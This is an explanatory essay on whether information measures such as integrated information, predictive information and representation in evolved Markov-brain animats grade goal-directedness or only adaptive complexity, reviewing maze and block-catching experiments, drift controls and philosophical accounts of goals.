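# Do information measures that rise with fitness grade goal-directedness, or only adaptive complexity?

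## What do these measures measure, and in what kind of artificial agent?

An animat is a simulated animal, a program with a few sensors, a small control network and some motors. It performs a task in a simulated world. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies living processes by building imitations of them, often design the control network by simulated evolution. They start with a population of random networks, give each animat a score, called its fitness, for how well it does the task, let the better ones reproduce with mutations, and repeat for thousands of generations.

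Biologists have long suspected that organisms grow more complex as they adapt. The idea is hard to test because nobody agrees on a definition of complexity, and because fitness is difficult to establish for anything much more complicated than a microbe. In a simulation, fitness is known exactly. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) used this advantage in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* to judge several candidate measures of complexity, all based on information theory. They reasoned that a measure that stays flat while a lineage gets better at exploiting its world probably fails to capture complex processing. The measures they tested rose with fitness.

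The rise in these measures with fitness could mean that fitter animats are also more goal-directed, with behaviour organised more tightly toward an outcome. It could also mean only that the task requires a certain amount of internal structure, which evolution supplies and the measures detect. This structure can be called adaptive complexity without implying any purpose. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what the measures quantify, which takes some care because papers in this literature sometimes use one name for several quantities or several names for one quantity.

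### An animat in a maze

The animat of Edlund and colleagues consists of twelve binary units, each on or off. Six are sensors: three detect a wall in front (straight ahead, front left, front right), two detect a wall touching either side, and one reads a beacon. Four are internal units with no direct contact with the world. The last two are motors, which can move the animat but not turn it. It steps forward when both are on, steps sideways when only one is on (left or right depending on which), and stays put when both are off.

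The animat's world is a long corridor crossed by walls, each with one door in a random position. Inside each doorway, the beacon sensor is 1 if the next door lies to the right and 0 if it lies straight ahead or to the left. This signal disappears when the animat leaves the doorway, so to use it the animat must store the bit in its own units until it reaches the next wall and has to move one way or the other. An animat that does not store the bit can still get through the maze, but it takes longer.

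The controller is a Markov brain, which Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Brains*, describe as a buffer of unit states plus a set of logic gates. At every time step, all the gates act in parallel, each reading some of the units and writing new values into some of them. In the maze experiment, a gate has at most four inputs and three outputs. Each gate has a table giving the probability of every output pattern for every input pattern, so it may behave like a deterministic AND, a noisy AND, or a function with no standard name. If several gates write into the same unit, the unit comes on if any of them writes a 1.

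"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one, which still allows memory. A gate can preserve a bit through a loop, by reading a unit and writing the same value back into it at every step. The program clears all units before each update, so a brain without such a loop cannot retain anything. A brain's wiring counts as recurrent if it contains feedback loops between different units, and as feedforward if it does not. Loops from a unit back to itself do not affect this classification.

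A genome encodes all of this as a circular list of integers between 0 and 255. A program reads along the list until it meets the pair 42, 213, which marks the start of a gene. The next numbers set how many inputs and outputs the gate has, then which units it reads, then which it writes to, and the rest fill in the probability table. Mutations alter, copy or delete single numbers or whole genes, at an average of one change per genome per generation. After 50,000 generations, only about 15% of the genome still coded for gates connected to the main network. The conversion from integers to probabilities never yields exactly zero, so every brain behaves slightly randomly. A controller that Edlund and colleagues wrote by hand under the same constraint reached 93% of maximal fitness, so that is roughly the highest fitness a brain can reach.

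### Selection and the line of descent

An animat lives for 300 time steps. At each step $t$ it scores $(D-d_t)/D + L_t$, where $d_t$ is its distance from the last doorway of the maze, $D$ is the largest distance possible, and $L_t$ is the number of times it has already passed that doorway. (The maze wraps around, so a fast animat goes through it repeatedly.) The experimenters divide the total by the best score attainable in that maze, run the animat ten times, and take the geometric mean, so a zero in any run makes the final score zero. The three best animats in a population of 300 pass unchanged into the next generation. The others leave mutated offspring in proportion to their fitness, up to ten each. Every hundred generations a new maze replaces the old one to keep lineages from adapting to one layout, and a separate score on ten unfamiliar mazes checks that this has worked. Edlund and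 colleagues ran the procedure 64 times, for 50,000 generations each.

Nothing in that procedure refers to information, integration or representation. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) repeated the experiment with the same animat in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*. They stress that the experimenters reward only progress through the maze, so any link between fitness and complexity has to come from the task and the brains.

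The best animat of a generation may only have guessed a run of doors correctly, so Edlund and colleagues follow a measure over evolutionary time along the line of descent instead. Genomes are not mixed, so each animat has exactly one parent, and its ancestry can be traced back from the final population. Traced back to generation 49,000, the 300 lines have almost certainly merged into one. An animat is on this line only if its descendants kept being selected, so a single lucky run is not enough to put it there.

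In one of the 64 lineages, the animat at generation 2,000 steps forward whenever it faces an opening and otherwise wanders at random, reaching about 16% of maximal fitness. By generation 14,000 it keeps moving in one direction until it bumps into a side wall, then reverses, and scores 48%. Its descendant at generation 49,000 stores the beacon's value in one internal unit, moves accordingly at the next wall, and reaches 88%. Every 500 generations along each lineage, the experimenters run the animat through the control mazes, record the states of all its units, and compute their measures from those states.

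### What sensors tell about motors

All the measures start from entropy, the uncertainty about the state of a variable, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning the other:

$$I(X:Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

Here $H(Y|X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so $X$ carries as much information about $Y$ as $Y$ does about $X$.

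Sensorimotor information is the mutual information $I(S_t : A_{t+1})$, where $S$ is the joint state of the animat's sensors and $A$ is the joint state of its motors (actuators). It measures how much the sensor readings at one moment reduce uncertainty about the motor states one step later. With two binary motors, it cannot exceed 2 bits.

If a sensor is on or off at random with equal probability, and a motor copies it one step later, the two share 1 bit of information, because the sensor reading removes all of the motor's 1 bit of uncertainty. If the copying fails one time in ten, the reading leaves $-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47$ bit of uncertainty, and the shared information falls to about 0.53 bit. At a 50% error rate, the information is zero. Above 50% it rises again, and a motor that always does the opposite of its sensor shares the full 1 bit with it.

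Suppose an agent's sensor signals a wall on the right. A motor that steers away from the wall and a motor that steers into it have the same sensorimotor information, because the formula contains no term for whether a response does any good. Sensorimotor information is connected to success in an evolving population because selection removes the agents that steer into walls.

Sensorimotor information also depends only on input-output behaviour. As Albantakis (2021) points out in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, two animats with identical input-output behaviour must have identical sensorimotor information, whatever their wiring. It is a poor measure for animats that rely on memory. Edlund and colleagues consider the limiting case of an animat that navigates entirely from memory. Any correlation between its current sensor readings and its next move would be an accident,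 however well it navigated.

### Whole-system information, and a confusion of names

Let $X$ be the joint state of all units, including sensors and motors. Whole-system predictive information, $I(X_t : X_{t+1})$, is the information that the animat's present state provides about its next state. Its upper limit is 12 bits for twelve binary units. Edlund and colleagues note that it reduces to sensorimotor information in a network with only sensors and motors. The two can differ when the network has internal units.

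Studies use the word "predictive" in different senses, so comparing their results by the name of the measure means comparing different things. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby introduced predictive information in 2001 as the information that the past of a data stream carries about its future. Edlund and colleagues applied the term to sensors and motors, treating the sensor reading as the past and the motor response as the future. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) does the same. Joshi and colleagues use a sense closer to the original, and say that their terminology differs from that of the earlier paper.

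| Quantity | Edlund and colleagues | Marstaller and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues | Albantakis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors now, motors next: $I(S_t : A_{t+1})$ | predictive information | predictive information | sensory-motor mutual information | sensor-motor mutual information |
| All units now, all units next: $I(X_t : X_{t+1})$ | total information | no separate name | predictive information | predictive information |

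Below, "sensorimotor information" means the quantity in the upper row and "predictive information" means the quantity in the lower row, unless otherwise noted.

### Integrated information

Predictive information can be large in a system of unrelated parts, each of which predicts only its own future. Integrated information, written Φ, is an attempt to discount this self-prediction. It comes from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. The theory holds that consciousness belongs to systems whose parts constrain one another in ways that cannot be explained by describing each part separately, and Φ measures how much they do so. The animat studies mostly use Φ as a measure of complexity and leave the claim about consciousness aside.

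The 2011 calculation goes as follows. Divide the units into $k$ parts, $P^{(1)}$ to $P^{(k)}$, and compute the effective information across that division:

$$EI = \sum_{i=1}^{k} H\!\left(P^{(i)}_t \,\middle|\, P^{(i)}_{t+1}\right) - H\!\left(X_t \,\middle|\, X_{t+1}\right)$$

The measure is the sum of the uncertainties about each part's previous state given only that part's present state, minus the uncertainty about the whole's previous state given the whole's present state. This difference is the information lost by treating the parts separately.

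Cutting through tightly linked units easily gives a large value, so the calculation looks for the weakest division. It divides the effective information across every possible division by $(k-1)$ times the number of units in the smallest part, then picks the division with the lowest corrected value. Without this correction, the weakest division would nearly always be one that separates a single unit from the rest. The correction is used only to choose the division, and Φ is the uncorrected effective information across it.

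A single disconnected unit reduces the Φ of the whole network to zero, so the calculation repeats the search for subsets of units and keeps the subset with the highest Φ, called the main complex. Edlund and colleagues give the example of a network of seven AND gates, where Φ is 0.269 bits for all seven units and 1.327 bits for the best five. The amount of computation grows very quickly with network size. Twelve units can be divided in more than four million ways, and for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* the number of ways has 458 digits.

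Two networks, each with two units, A and B, show what Φ adds. Each network is equally likely to start in any of the four joint states.

In the first network, each unit copies its own state at every step. The pair's present state determines its next one, which gives 2 bits of predictive information. Separating the two units loses none of this information, because each unit's past state can still be inferred from its own present state, so Φ is 0.

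In the second network, A and B swap states. The pair's present state again determines its next state, which gives 2 bits. But A's present state now depends only on B's previous state, so it carries no information about A's own past. Each unit alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its own past, while the pair together leaves none, so Φ is 2 bits.

So Φ distinguishes two networks that predictive information does not, as its inventors intended. But the swapping network has no task and pursues nothing. By the 2011 formula, its Φ still equals or exceeds that of almost every animat that evolved in the maze, since the Φ of their main complexes nearly always stayed below 2 bits. Any connection between high Φ and competence must therefore come from something other than the definition of Φ.

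### Representation

The last measure, R, concerns the relation between a brain and its world. Marstaller and colleagues devised it for a different animat, one with four sensors, ten internal units and two motors, which has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. They define

$$R = H(E:M|S) = I(E:M) - I(E:M:S)$$

where $E$ stands for selected features of the environment, $M$ for the states of the internal units and motors, and $S$ for the sensor states. $I(E:M)$ is the information that the brain's states carry about the world, and $I(E:M:S)$ is the part of it that the sensors carry too. R is what remains: information about the world that the brain holds over and above what its sensors are delivering at that moment.

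The subtraction is meant to exclude cases like a camera. A camera's internal state matches the scene in front of it in great detail, but its light sensor fully determines that state, so R is zero. For the same reason, an internal unit that copies the beacon while the animat still stands in the doorway of the maze adds nothing to R. A step later the beacon sensor is blank, and a unit that still holds the reading can add up to 1 bit. Memory of relevant facts therefore raises R, whereas it lowers sensorimotor information.

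R depends on the experimenter's choice of $E$. The block-catching world has 1,600 possible states, which Marstaller and colleagues reduced to four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the left or the right, whether it is small or large, and which way it is moving. They grant that this choice reflects their own view of what is salient. They also write that what a system represents depends on its goals, which distinguishes it from a camera. But the formula for R includes no term for goals. If goals enter at all, they do so when the experimenter picks the features that matter for the task, and a less apt choice would give the same brain a different R.

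### Recorded behaviour and imposed states

Sensorimotor information, predictive information, R and the 2011 version of Φ are observational measures, which use probabilities that the experimenters estimate by watching the animat perform its task. Albantakis stresses that their values depend on the environment in which the animat was recorded, and so are not intrinsic properties of the agent. For an interventional measure, the experimenter instead sets the network into each of its possible states, usually giving every state equal weight, and observes what follows. A twelve-unit brain has 4,096 states, and it may pass through very few of them in the maze.

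The swapping network shows how much the choice between observation and intervention can matter. If A and B are always both on or both off in normal operation, a recording contains only those two joint states. Predictive information drops to 1 bit, and Φ drops to 0 because A always equals B, so A's past can now be inferred from A's present state. If we instead set the network into all four states by hand, both measures return to 2 bits, though the wiring hasn't changed. Intervention captures the interdependence that the network's mechanism allows, including any that observation misses because it doesn't occur in normal operation.

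Neither procedure is correct in general, and the choice between them depends on the question. An agent may have a mechanism that would integrate information in situations that never arise, but it is hard to see how that mechanism helps the agent do anything. The terminology is again confusing. Albantakis uses "effective information" for the interventional counterpart of predictive information, computed over the whole system with all prior states equally likely, while Edlund and colleagues use it for the information lost when the system is divided into parts.

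Some versions of Φ are observational and others are interventional. Edlund and colleagues based theirs on the version Balduzzi and Tononi published in 2008, which assumes that all prior states are equally likely. For a moving animat, they replaced that assumption with the recorded frequencies of those states, which made their Φ observational. The next official version, IIT 3.0 of 2014, is interventional and assigns a value to a network in one particular state. It first measures how much the current state of each small set of units constrains the network's previous and next states beyond what the set's parts do separately, then uses these constraints to calculate Φ for the whole network.

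In the current version, which Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out, there are two quantities where earlier papers had one. System integrated information, $\varphi_s$, decides which set of units forms a complex. On the side of effects it is

$$\varphi_e = p(s'|s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'|s)}{p^{\theta}(s'|s)}$$

where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next state that $s$ most strongly specifies, and $p^{\theta}$ the probability of $s'$ after the weakest cut has replaced some connections with random noise. A matching formula covers causes, and $\varphi_s$ is the smaller of the two results. The capital Φ is now something else, the sum of the integrated information of all the separate constraints inside the complex and of the overlaps between them. The two can come apart dramatically. Albantakis and colleagues compare two three-unit networks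 that both have a $\varphi_s$ of 2, in the theory's own unit, the "intrinsic bit". One has a Φ of 21.01 and the other a Φ of 3.64.

| | Φ of 2011 | IIT 3.0 | IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the probabilities | recorded behaviour | imposed states, equally weighted | imposed states, equally weighted |
| A value describes | an average over behaviour | one current state | one current state |
| Purely feedforward network | can score above zero | Φ = 0 | $\varphi_s$ = 0 |

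The bottom row is the one that matters in practice for animats, and the copying motor illustrates it. By the 2011 formula, the sensor's present state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the sensor's past, and the motor's present state leaves 1 bit about the motor's past. Together they leave only 1 bit, because the motor has copied the sensor's past state. Φ is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit for a plain reflex. Under IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0 the same reflex gets zero, since the motor never acts back on the sensor. This case is not marginal, because in the maze experiment of Edlund and colleagues the main complex usually consisted of sensors and motors, with the memory unit joining occasionally. In the brains Albantakis studied, feedback ran only among the internal units, so a complex under IIT 3.0 could contain only those units.

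A result obtained with one Φ therefore cannot simply be carried over to another. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, make a related objection to brain research, where researchers often describe a measure computed from recordings as an approximation to Φ. They argue that such measures should be called proxies, because an approximation requires a known bound on the error and none exists. When researchers tried several of these proxies on the same simple models, the proxies often moved in opposite directions under the same change of parameters. Barrett and colleagues add that Φ is not even well defined for a real brain, because the brain's next state depends on more than its present one.

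Markov brains avoid that second difficulty because they have a finite number of binary units, they update in discrete steps, and their next state depends only on the present one, as the theory's mathematics requires. Albantakis could therefore compute IIT 3.0 values directly for evolved brains with up to four internal units, using the software package PyPhi. But the theory yields one value per state, and to get a single figure for an animat she averaged these values, weighting each state by how often it occurred, so the figure still depends on a recording of the animat's activity.

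## How closely do the measures rise with fitness?

In the lineage that went from random wandering to storing the beacon's signal, every measure that Edlund and colleagues plotted rose and flattened along with fitness. All of them shifted around generation 15,000, when the lineage began to use the beacon. But measurements along one line of descent are not independent evidence, because each animat inherits nearly all of its brain from its parent. Edlund and colleagues therefore also compared animats across their 64 runs, using the ancestor at generation 49,000 from each.

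They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the animats by fitness and by the measure, then compares the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Because the correlation ignores the size of the differences, a high value means that fitter animats tend to score higher, but doesn't show how much higher.

| Measure | What it counts | Rank correlation with fitness |
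|---|---|---|
| Φ of the main complex | information lost at the weakest division of the best subset of units | 0.937 |
| Atomic Φ | information lost when every unit is a part of its own | 0.784 |
| Multi-information | dependence among the units at a single moment | 0.776 |
| Sensorimotor information | what the sensors tell about the next motor states | 0.63 |
| Synergistic information | predictive information of the whole, minus what each unit predicts about itself | 0.553 |
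| Predictive information | what all units now tell about all units next | 0.335 |

All six correlations are statistically significant, the weakest with a p-value of 0.007. Atomic Φ is attractive because calculating it doesn't require a search through millions of possible divisions of the system. It equals the sum of multi-information and synergistic information. Multi-information is calculated without reference to time, yet it correlates with fitness nearly as well on its own. Much of atomic Φ's correlation with fitness may therefore reflect units that tend to be on or off together, whatever they do with information from one step to the next.

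Predictive information tracks fitness least closely, probably because it counts how well every unit predicts itself. In the fittest animat, three of the four internal units were connected to the rest of the brain but had no effect on performance. Edlund and colleagues established this with knock-out tests, fixing a unit at a constant value and checking whether fitness dropped. They expected sensorimotor information to track fitness less closely the more a brain relied on memory. In some runs it tracked fitness well anyway, and they could not explain why.

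### One bit of memory

No animat can exceed 70% of maximal fitness without using the beacon, which takes at least one bit of memory. So the 64 runs fall into two groups, one above 70% and the other below about 60%. Knock-out tests showed, however, that one run used the beacon but never got past 60%.

Could this split alone produce a correlation of 0.937? Suppose that Φ did nothing except separate the clumps, so that every run in the upper clump had a higher Φ than every run in the lower one, with the order inside each clump left to chance. If a fraction $p$ of the runs is in the upper clump, the expected rank correlation is

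$$\rho = 3p(1-p)$$

The rank correlation from the split alone peaks at 0.75, when half the runs evolve the memory, and drops to 0.56 when only a quarter do. With 64 runs, luck in the ordering would typically shift the peak value by about 0.03. So the split is not enough to explain the correlation for Φ of the main complex, which must also put runs in roughly the right order within each group. The correlations for atomic Φ and multi-information are barely above 0.75, and a crude detector of the memory bit might do about as well.

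Even a correlation of 0.937 does not establish that Φ follows fitness smoothly, because behaviour in the maze improves in stages. A measure that put $k$ equally common stages in the right order, and carried no other information about fitness, would have an expected correlation of $1 - 1/k^2$, which is 0.94 for four stages.

### A minimum for each level of fitness

Joshi and colleagues ran 126 new histories of 60,000 generations each. When they repeated Edlund and colleagues' calculation, with one animat per history, they found a correlation of 0.79 between Φ and fitness, compared with 0.94 in the original. An even two-way split could produce a correlation nearly as high as 0.79.

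They also calculated a separate correlation within each history, from animats sampled every 1,000 generations. The 126 coefficients had a mean of 0.69 and a reported variance of 0.24. If that figure is a variance and not a standard deviation, at least one coefficient must have been negative, because numbers between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot vary so much. Joshi and colleagues justify the within-history calculation by arguing that mutation is random, so averages over one long history should match averages over many, provided the history has had time to settle. A lineage whose fitness is still rising has not settled, so these coefficients are better as descriptions of individual histories than as tests.

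More importantly, when they plotted all of the roughly 7,500 sampled animats by fitness and Φ, the points had a sharp lower edge that rose with fitness. Many points lay just above the edge, and none lay below it. Sensorimotor information and predictive information also had lower edges, and the edge for predictive information persisted when the two states were up to eight steps apart. None of the measures showed an upper edge, apart from the limits set by entropy.

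The data support only the claim that animats at a given level of fitness have at least a certain Φ, and that this minimum rises with fitness. An animat whose Φ is well above the minimum for 80% fitness may still be only 20% fit. Φ therefore does not grade competence, let alone goal-directedness, because more Φ does not always mean more competence.

Even this claim rests on the absence of points below the edge, and evolution selected for fitness, not for low Φ. Einstein, a controller that Joshi and colleagues designed by hand, gives some independent support. It is close to the best that the noisy gates permit, and its Φ of 1.68 bits lies just above the minimum for its fitness. But its designers were also aiming for speed, so a fast animat with less Φ could still exist. The edge also comes from a single maze. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) later varied the task in *Evolution of Integrated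 Causal Structures in Animats*, using four block-catching games.

The upper edge may be missing because many different wirings achieve the same fitness, which biologists call degeneracy, and because extra machinery doesn't reduce an animat's fitness in these simulations. A lineage can therefore pick up surplus complexity without gaining or losing fitness. Joshi and colleagues use this to reinterpret the earlier result. They argue that Φ correlates strongly with fitness when the animats happen to lie near the minimum, and that the correlation weakens as more of them drift above it. Real brain tissue uses energy, which would presumably keep brains closer to the minimum. Φ would then look more like a grade of goal-directedness, but only because the energy used by surplus tissue limits complexity.

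### Representation in two kinds of network

Marstaller and colleagues looked for a similar rise in R, their measure of representation, in their block-catching animat. The animat sits on the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid. Small blocks are two cells wide and large ones four, and each falls diagonally for 20 steps. The animat's sensors look upward, with a blind gap of two cells in the middle, and only three of their eight possible patterns identify the size of the block. The animat has to compare readings from at least two moments, so this task needs memory too. Fitness is the share of correct outcomes over all 80 starting situations.

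They evolved two kinds of controller with 16 units each. One was a Markov brain with deterministic gates. The other was an artificial neural network, in which each unit adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a smooth curve. The network's wiring could evolve along with its weights. They ran evolution 200 times for each kind, with 10,000 generations per run. For comparison, they generated 100,000 random controllers of each kind and found no difference between the kinds in fitness or R.

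During evolution, 18 of the 200 Markov brains reached perfect fitness, while the best neural network got 77 of 80 blocks right. R rose along the lines of descent in both groups, but more in the Markov brains. Marstaller and colleagues plot this rise as curves averaged over the 200 lineages and give no number for it. The four yes-or-no features cap R at 4 bits, and the sensors alone determine one of them (whether any sensor is active), which leaves at most 3 bits.

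Marstaller and colleagues report the rank correlation between R and fitness at the end of the runs. It was 0.55 among Markov brains and −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among neural networks. R and fitness rose in both groups, but fitter animats tended to have more R only among the Markov brains. Two quantities that both rise over 10,000 generations will look linked when plotted against time, whether or not one depends on the other. Marstaller and colleagues conclude that R increases with fitness independently of the system used. That holds for the averaged curves, but not for the comparison between individual neural networks.

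R tracked fitness even less closely in an earlier attempt, where they evolved neural networks with fixed wiring. Fitness rose while R stayed roughly constant, so they made the wiring evolvable. They suggest that memory is easy to build from logic gates and hard to build from smooth summation. That may well be right, but it means that R depends on what the animat is built from as well as on how well it performs. Φ does not always rise either. In *Integrated Information in Genetically Evolved Braitenberg Vehicles*, Pae and Krichmar (2025) found that Φ fell over the generations in small simulated robots that evolved to steer towards or away from a light.

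R also depends on the time at which the world's state is measured. The brains' states held more information about the world one step earlier than about the present, and still more about the world two steps earlier. At three steps the value dropped. Marstaller and colleagues attribute this to the task, since an animat needs at least two steps to see which way a block is moving and must act soon afterwards.

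### Can complexity rise without selection?

In the examples so far, these measures have risen alongside selection for a task. Evolutionary biologists have long argued over whether complexity needs selection to rise. Life had to begin simple, and random change that starts near the minimum can raise complexity further than it can lower it. The biologist John Maynard Smith called this the "obvious and uninteresting explanation" for the growth of complexity. The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea called a trend driven if selection favours greater complexity, and passive if it comes from drift away from a lower limit. Miconi (2008) argues in *Evolution and Complexity* that the overall growth of complexity in evolution is most reasonably read as passive.

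Joshi and colleagues ran two controls in the maze. In the first, each generation was a random sample of the previous one, with mutations, and the animats never evolved significant fitness. In the second, they let 64 populations evolve normally for 45,000 generations, reaching a maximum fitness of 91.27% and a maximum Φ of 1.57 bits. They then replaced selection with random choice, and within 1,000 generations the highest fitness was 0.03% and the corresponding Φ was 0.12 bits.

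Drift alone, then, does not keep Φ high in this maze. But the second control is weaker evidence about wiring than it looks, because this Φ is calculated from recorded behaviour. An animat that makes almost no progress down the corridor meets few different sensor readings, so its units pass through few states, and any measure based on the variety of those states has to be small. Some of the collapse in Φ may therefore reflect the collapse in behaviour rather than a change in wiring.

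A more careful control comes from Polyworld, a simulated ecology created by Larry Yaeger of Indiana University. Its agents see a row of pixels, and they can move, turn, eat, fight and mate. No experimenter scores them. An agent leaves descendants if it finds enough food to survive and meets a partner that is also trying to mate. The measure is a relative of multi-information:

$$C(X) = H(X) - \sum_i H(x_i \mid X - x_i)$$

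Here $X$ is the joint state of the network and $X - x_i$ is the state of every unit except unit $i$. C is the part of the network's uncertainty that comes from the units' dependence on one another. It is zero if the units are independent and low if they all change together.

Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, ran ten simulations with natural selection and recorded the time of every birth and death. They then reran each one from the same starting conditions in "lockstep mode", where a random agent died whenever an agent had died in the original, and two random agents produced a child whenever two agents had done so in the original. The copy therefore had the same population history and comparable amounts of mutation, but nothing an agent did affected its chances of reproducing.

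Over about the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps, complexity rose significantly faster with selection than without it, because the founding agents could not sustain their numbers and had to improve or die out. The selected populations then levelled off, and the unselected ones caught up by step 7,000. From about step 8,000 to the end, the unselected populations were significantly more complex, at roughly 0.33 against 0.275. Yaeger and colleagues explain the plateau by saying that selection had found a good enough solution, after which most changes were harmful and selection removed them. Three of the ten selected populations made a second jump late in the run, to about the level the unselected populations had reached.

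From step 8,000 onwards, the populations evolving without selection had higher average complexity, even though they had not learned to go where the food was. Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, compared where the agents lived with and without selection. With selection, they had gathered in the two food patches by about step 4,000, roughly in proportion to the food in each, but without selection they never did.

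This result held up under a different method. Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, a doctoral thesis from Indiana University, ran ten new pairs for 15,000 steps. He calculated complexity from the networks' responses to random noise instead of the activity recorded during each agent's life, which removes the worry that agents with and without selection had simply seen different things. The complexity curves agreed closely with the earlier ones. Eating and mating became more frequent only in the runs with selection.

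Drift does not always explain a rise in complexity. Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, evolved virtual creatures to move about and measured the complexity of their bodies instead of their brains. It rose more than chance would produce, which they take as evidence of a driven trend. Yaeger and colleagues think driven and undirected accounts may both be right, at different scales. Selection may always act on complexity within a species, raising it, lowering it or keeping it stable, while the sum of these trends across the whole tree of life could look undirected.

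Without selection, Φ collapsed in the maze, while complexity kept growing in Polyworld. The measures differ, but the starting points probably matter more. The Polyworld agents began with no internal neurons, and a thoroughly scrambled Polyworld genome codes for a fairly elaborate network, so drift increased complexity. The maze populations began with random genomes, which give poorly connected brains, so drift did not raise Φ above its starting level and lowered it in evolved brains. A rise in complexity along a single lineage could occur in either situation, so separating them requires running the same population from the same start with selection switched off.

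## What would make a rising score evidence of goal-directedness?

In the maze, the least Φ that an animat could get by with rose with fitness, and populations that lost selection soon lost their Φ as well. Getting from such findings to the claim that fitter animats are more goal-directed takes an argument in four steps:

1. The score rises with fitness.
2. Fitness is success at a task.
3. Success at a task is pursuit of a goal.
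4. So the score grades goal-directedness.

Ordinary language makes the steps easy to take. In a caption to a picture of the maze, Edlund and colleagues write that the animat's goal is to move as far across it as possible, and few readers would object. The caption describes what the experimenters reward, but the question is whether the animat itself has that goal.

### Testing the steps

The rise itself is an experimental finding about particular tasks, with no general theory behind it. Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, discusses the nearest thing to one, a set of models by Olivier Rivoire and Stanislas Leibler of populations in a changing environment. In these models, a population grows fastest when its agents extract as much information as possible from the environment, a quantity that Adami equates with sensorimotor information. The result holds only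 if all agents perceive the environment in the same way and get their information from nowhere else. An animat that remembers or inherits anything useful breaks that condition. If agents always act optimally, a different quantity is at its maximum:

$$I(S_t : A_{t+1} \mid S_{t-1})$$

This quantity is the information that the sensors give about the next motor states once the previous sensor reading is known. But evolution reaches optimal behaviour only at its end, if at all, so the formula cannot explain the rise before then. Adami concludes that no general expression relates these quantities to fitness.

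Edlund and colleagues also used the rise to decide which measures to trust. They concede that this biases the notion of complexity, since only useful features then count as complex. They hope that a measure that rises with fitness can later estimate functional complexity where fitness is unknown. Doing the same for goal-directedness requires an independent grade of goal-directedness to check the score against. Fitness can serve as that grade only if steps 2 and 3 hold.

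The experimenters defined fitness in the maze as success at a task, whereas in biology fitness is the expected number of offspring and has meaning only within one way of life. Edlund and colleagues remark that nobody can use it to compare an elephant with an ant. So a measure's strong correlation with fitness in one maze does not justify using that measure to compare agents from different environments.

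The weakest step is from success to pursuit. The program that picks the parents uses the formula for progress, but no animat ever receives it. Edlund and colleagues note that a signal from the world could in principle tune the gates during an animat's life, but they did not use this option. An animat can therefore earn fitness by reflex. The ancestor that wandered at random between openings got 16% of the maximum. Even full marks don't require pursuit, since every marble would get them if scored on how close to the bottom of a bowl it comes to rest.

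A system can also pursue a goal without achieving it. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that people can pursue things that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail. An animat that always returned to the start of the corridor, however far anyone moved it, would be tightly organised toward an outcome yet have a fitness close to zero.

Suppose that fitness nevertheless tracked goal-directedness fairly well. The score might still not, because correlations do not chain. If the score correlates with fitness at $r$, and fitness with goal-directedness at $s$, the correlation between score and goal-directedness can be as low as

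$$rs - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$$

which reaches zero when $r^2 + s^2 = 1$. With the 0.79 that Joshi and colleagues found for Φ, an $s$ of about 0.61 is low enough for the score to be unrelated to goal-directedness. With the 0.94 of the original experiment, $s$ would have to fall to about 0.35. None of the animat studies estimates $s$, since that would require grading the animats' goal-directedness separately.

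The score should rise with fitness whether it reflects goals or only the machinery that the task requires. Evidence of goal-directedness therefore has to come from cases where these two readings predict different results, and which cases those are depends on what goal-directedness is.

### Persistence and plasticity

Some accounts identify goal-directedness by behaviour. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) take two signature properties from Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and Ernest Nagel (1979). Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is the capacity to find a course to the goal from many starting points. A homing torpedo is persistent because it resumes the chase after the noise of passing whales has drawn it away, and plastic because it finds the ship whether launched from the south or the west.

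But a marble in a bowl has both too. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by adding conditions on a system's internal make-up, and the philosopher Mark Bedau examines the possible versions of these conditions in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. If at least two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If two independent forces must restore the goal state, a steel pendulum with a magnet under it qualifies. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum, but it also excludes a genuine case. In mammals, kidneys and muscles together keep the blood at about 90% water, yet each responds only to the blood and not to the other. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to define goal-directedness without any reference to value.

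If Bedau is right, no information measure can be enough, since none contains a term for good or bad. Still, Nagel provides the best philosophical support for inferring goal-directedness from complexity. On his view, marbles are too simple to have goals, so internal complexity matters. But he made complexity a requirement in addition to persistence and plasticity, not a replacement for them or a scale on which more complexity means more goal-directedness.

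Lee and McShea do offer a scale for grading systems that most people agree are goal-directed, setting aside the question of which systems are. They define persistence as how much more likely than chance an entity is to move toward the goal after a disturbance, so a bacterium that swims steadily away from its food has none, however straight its path. They measure plasticity by comparing the lengths of an entity's paths from different starting distances with those of an entity that heads straight for the goal. They applied both measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a gradient of heat, and found that the two properties seem partly independent.

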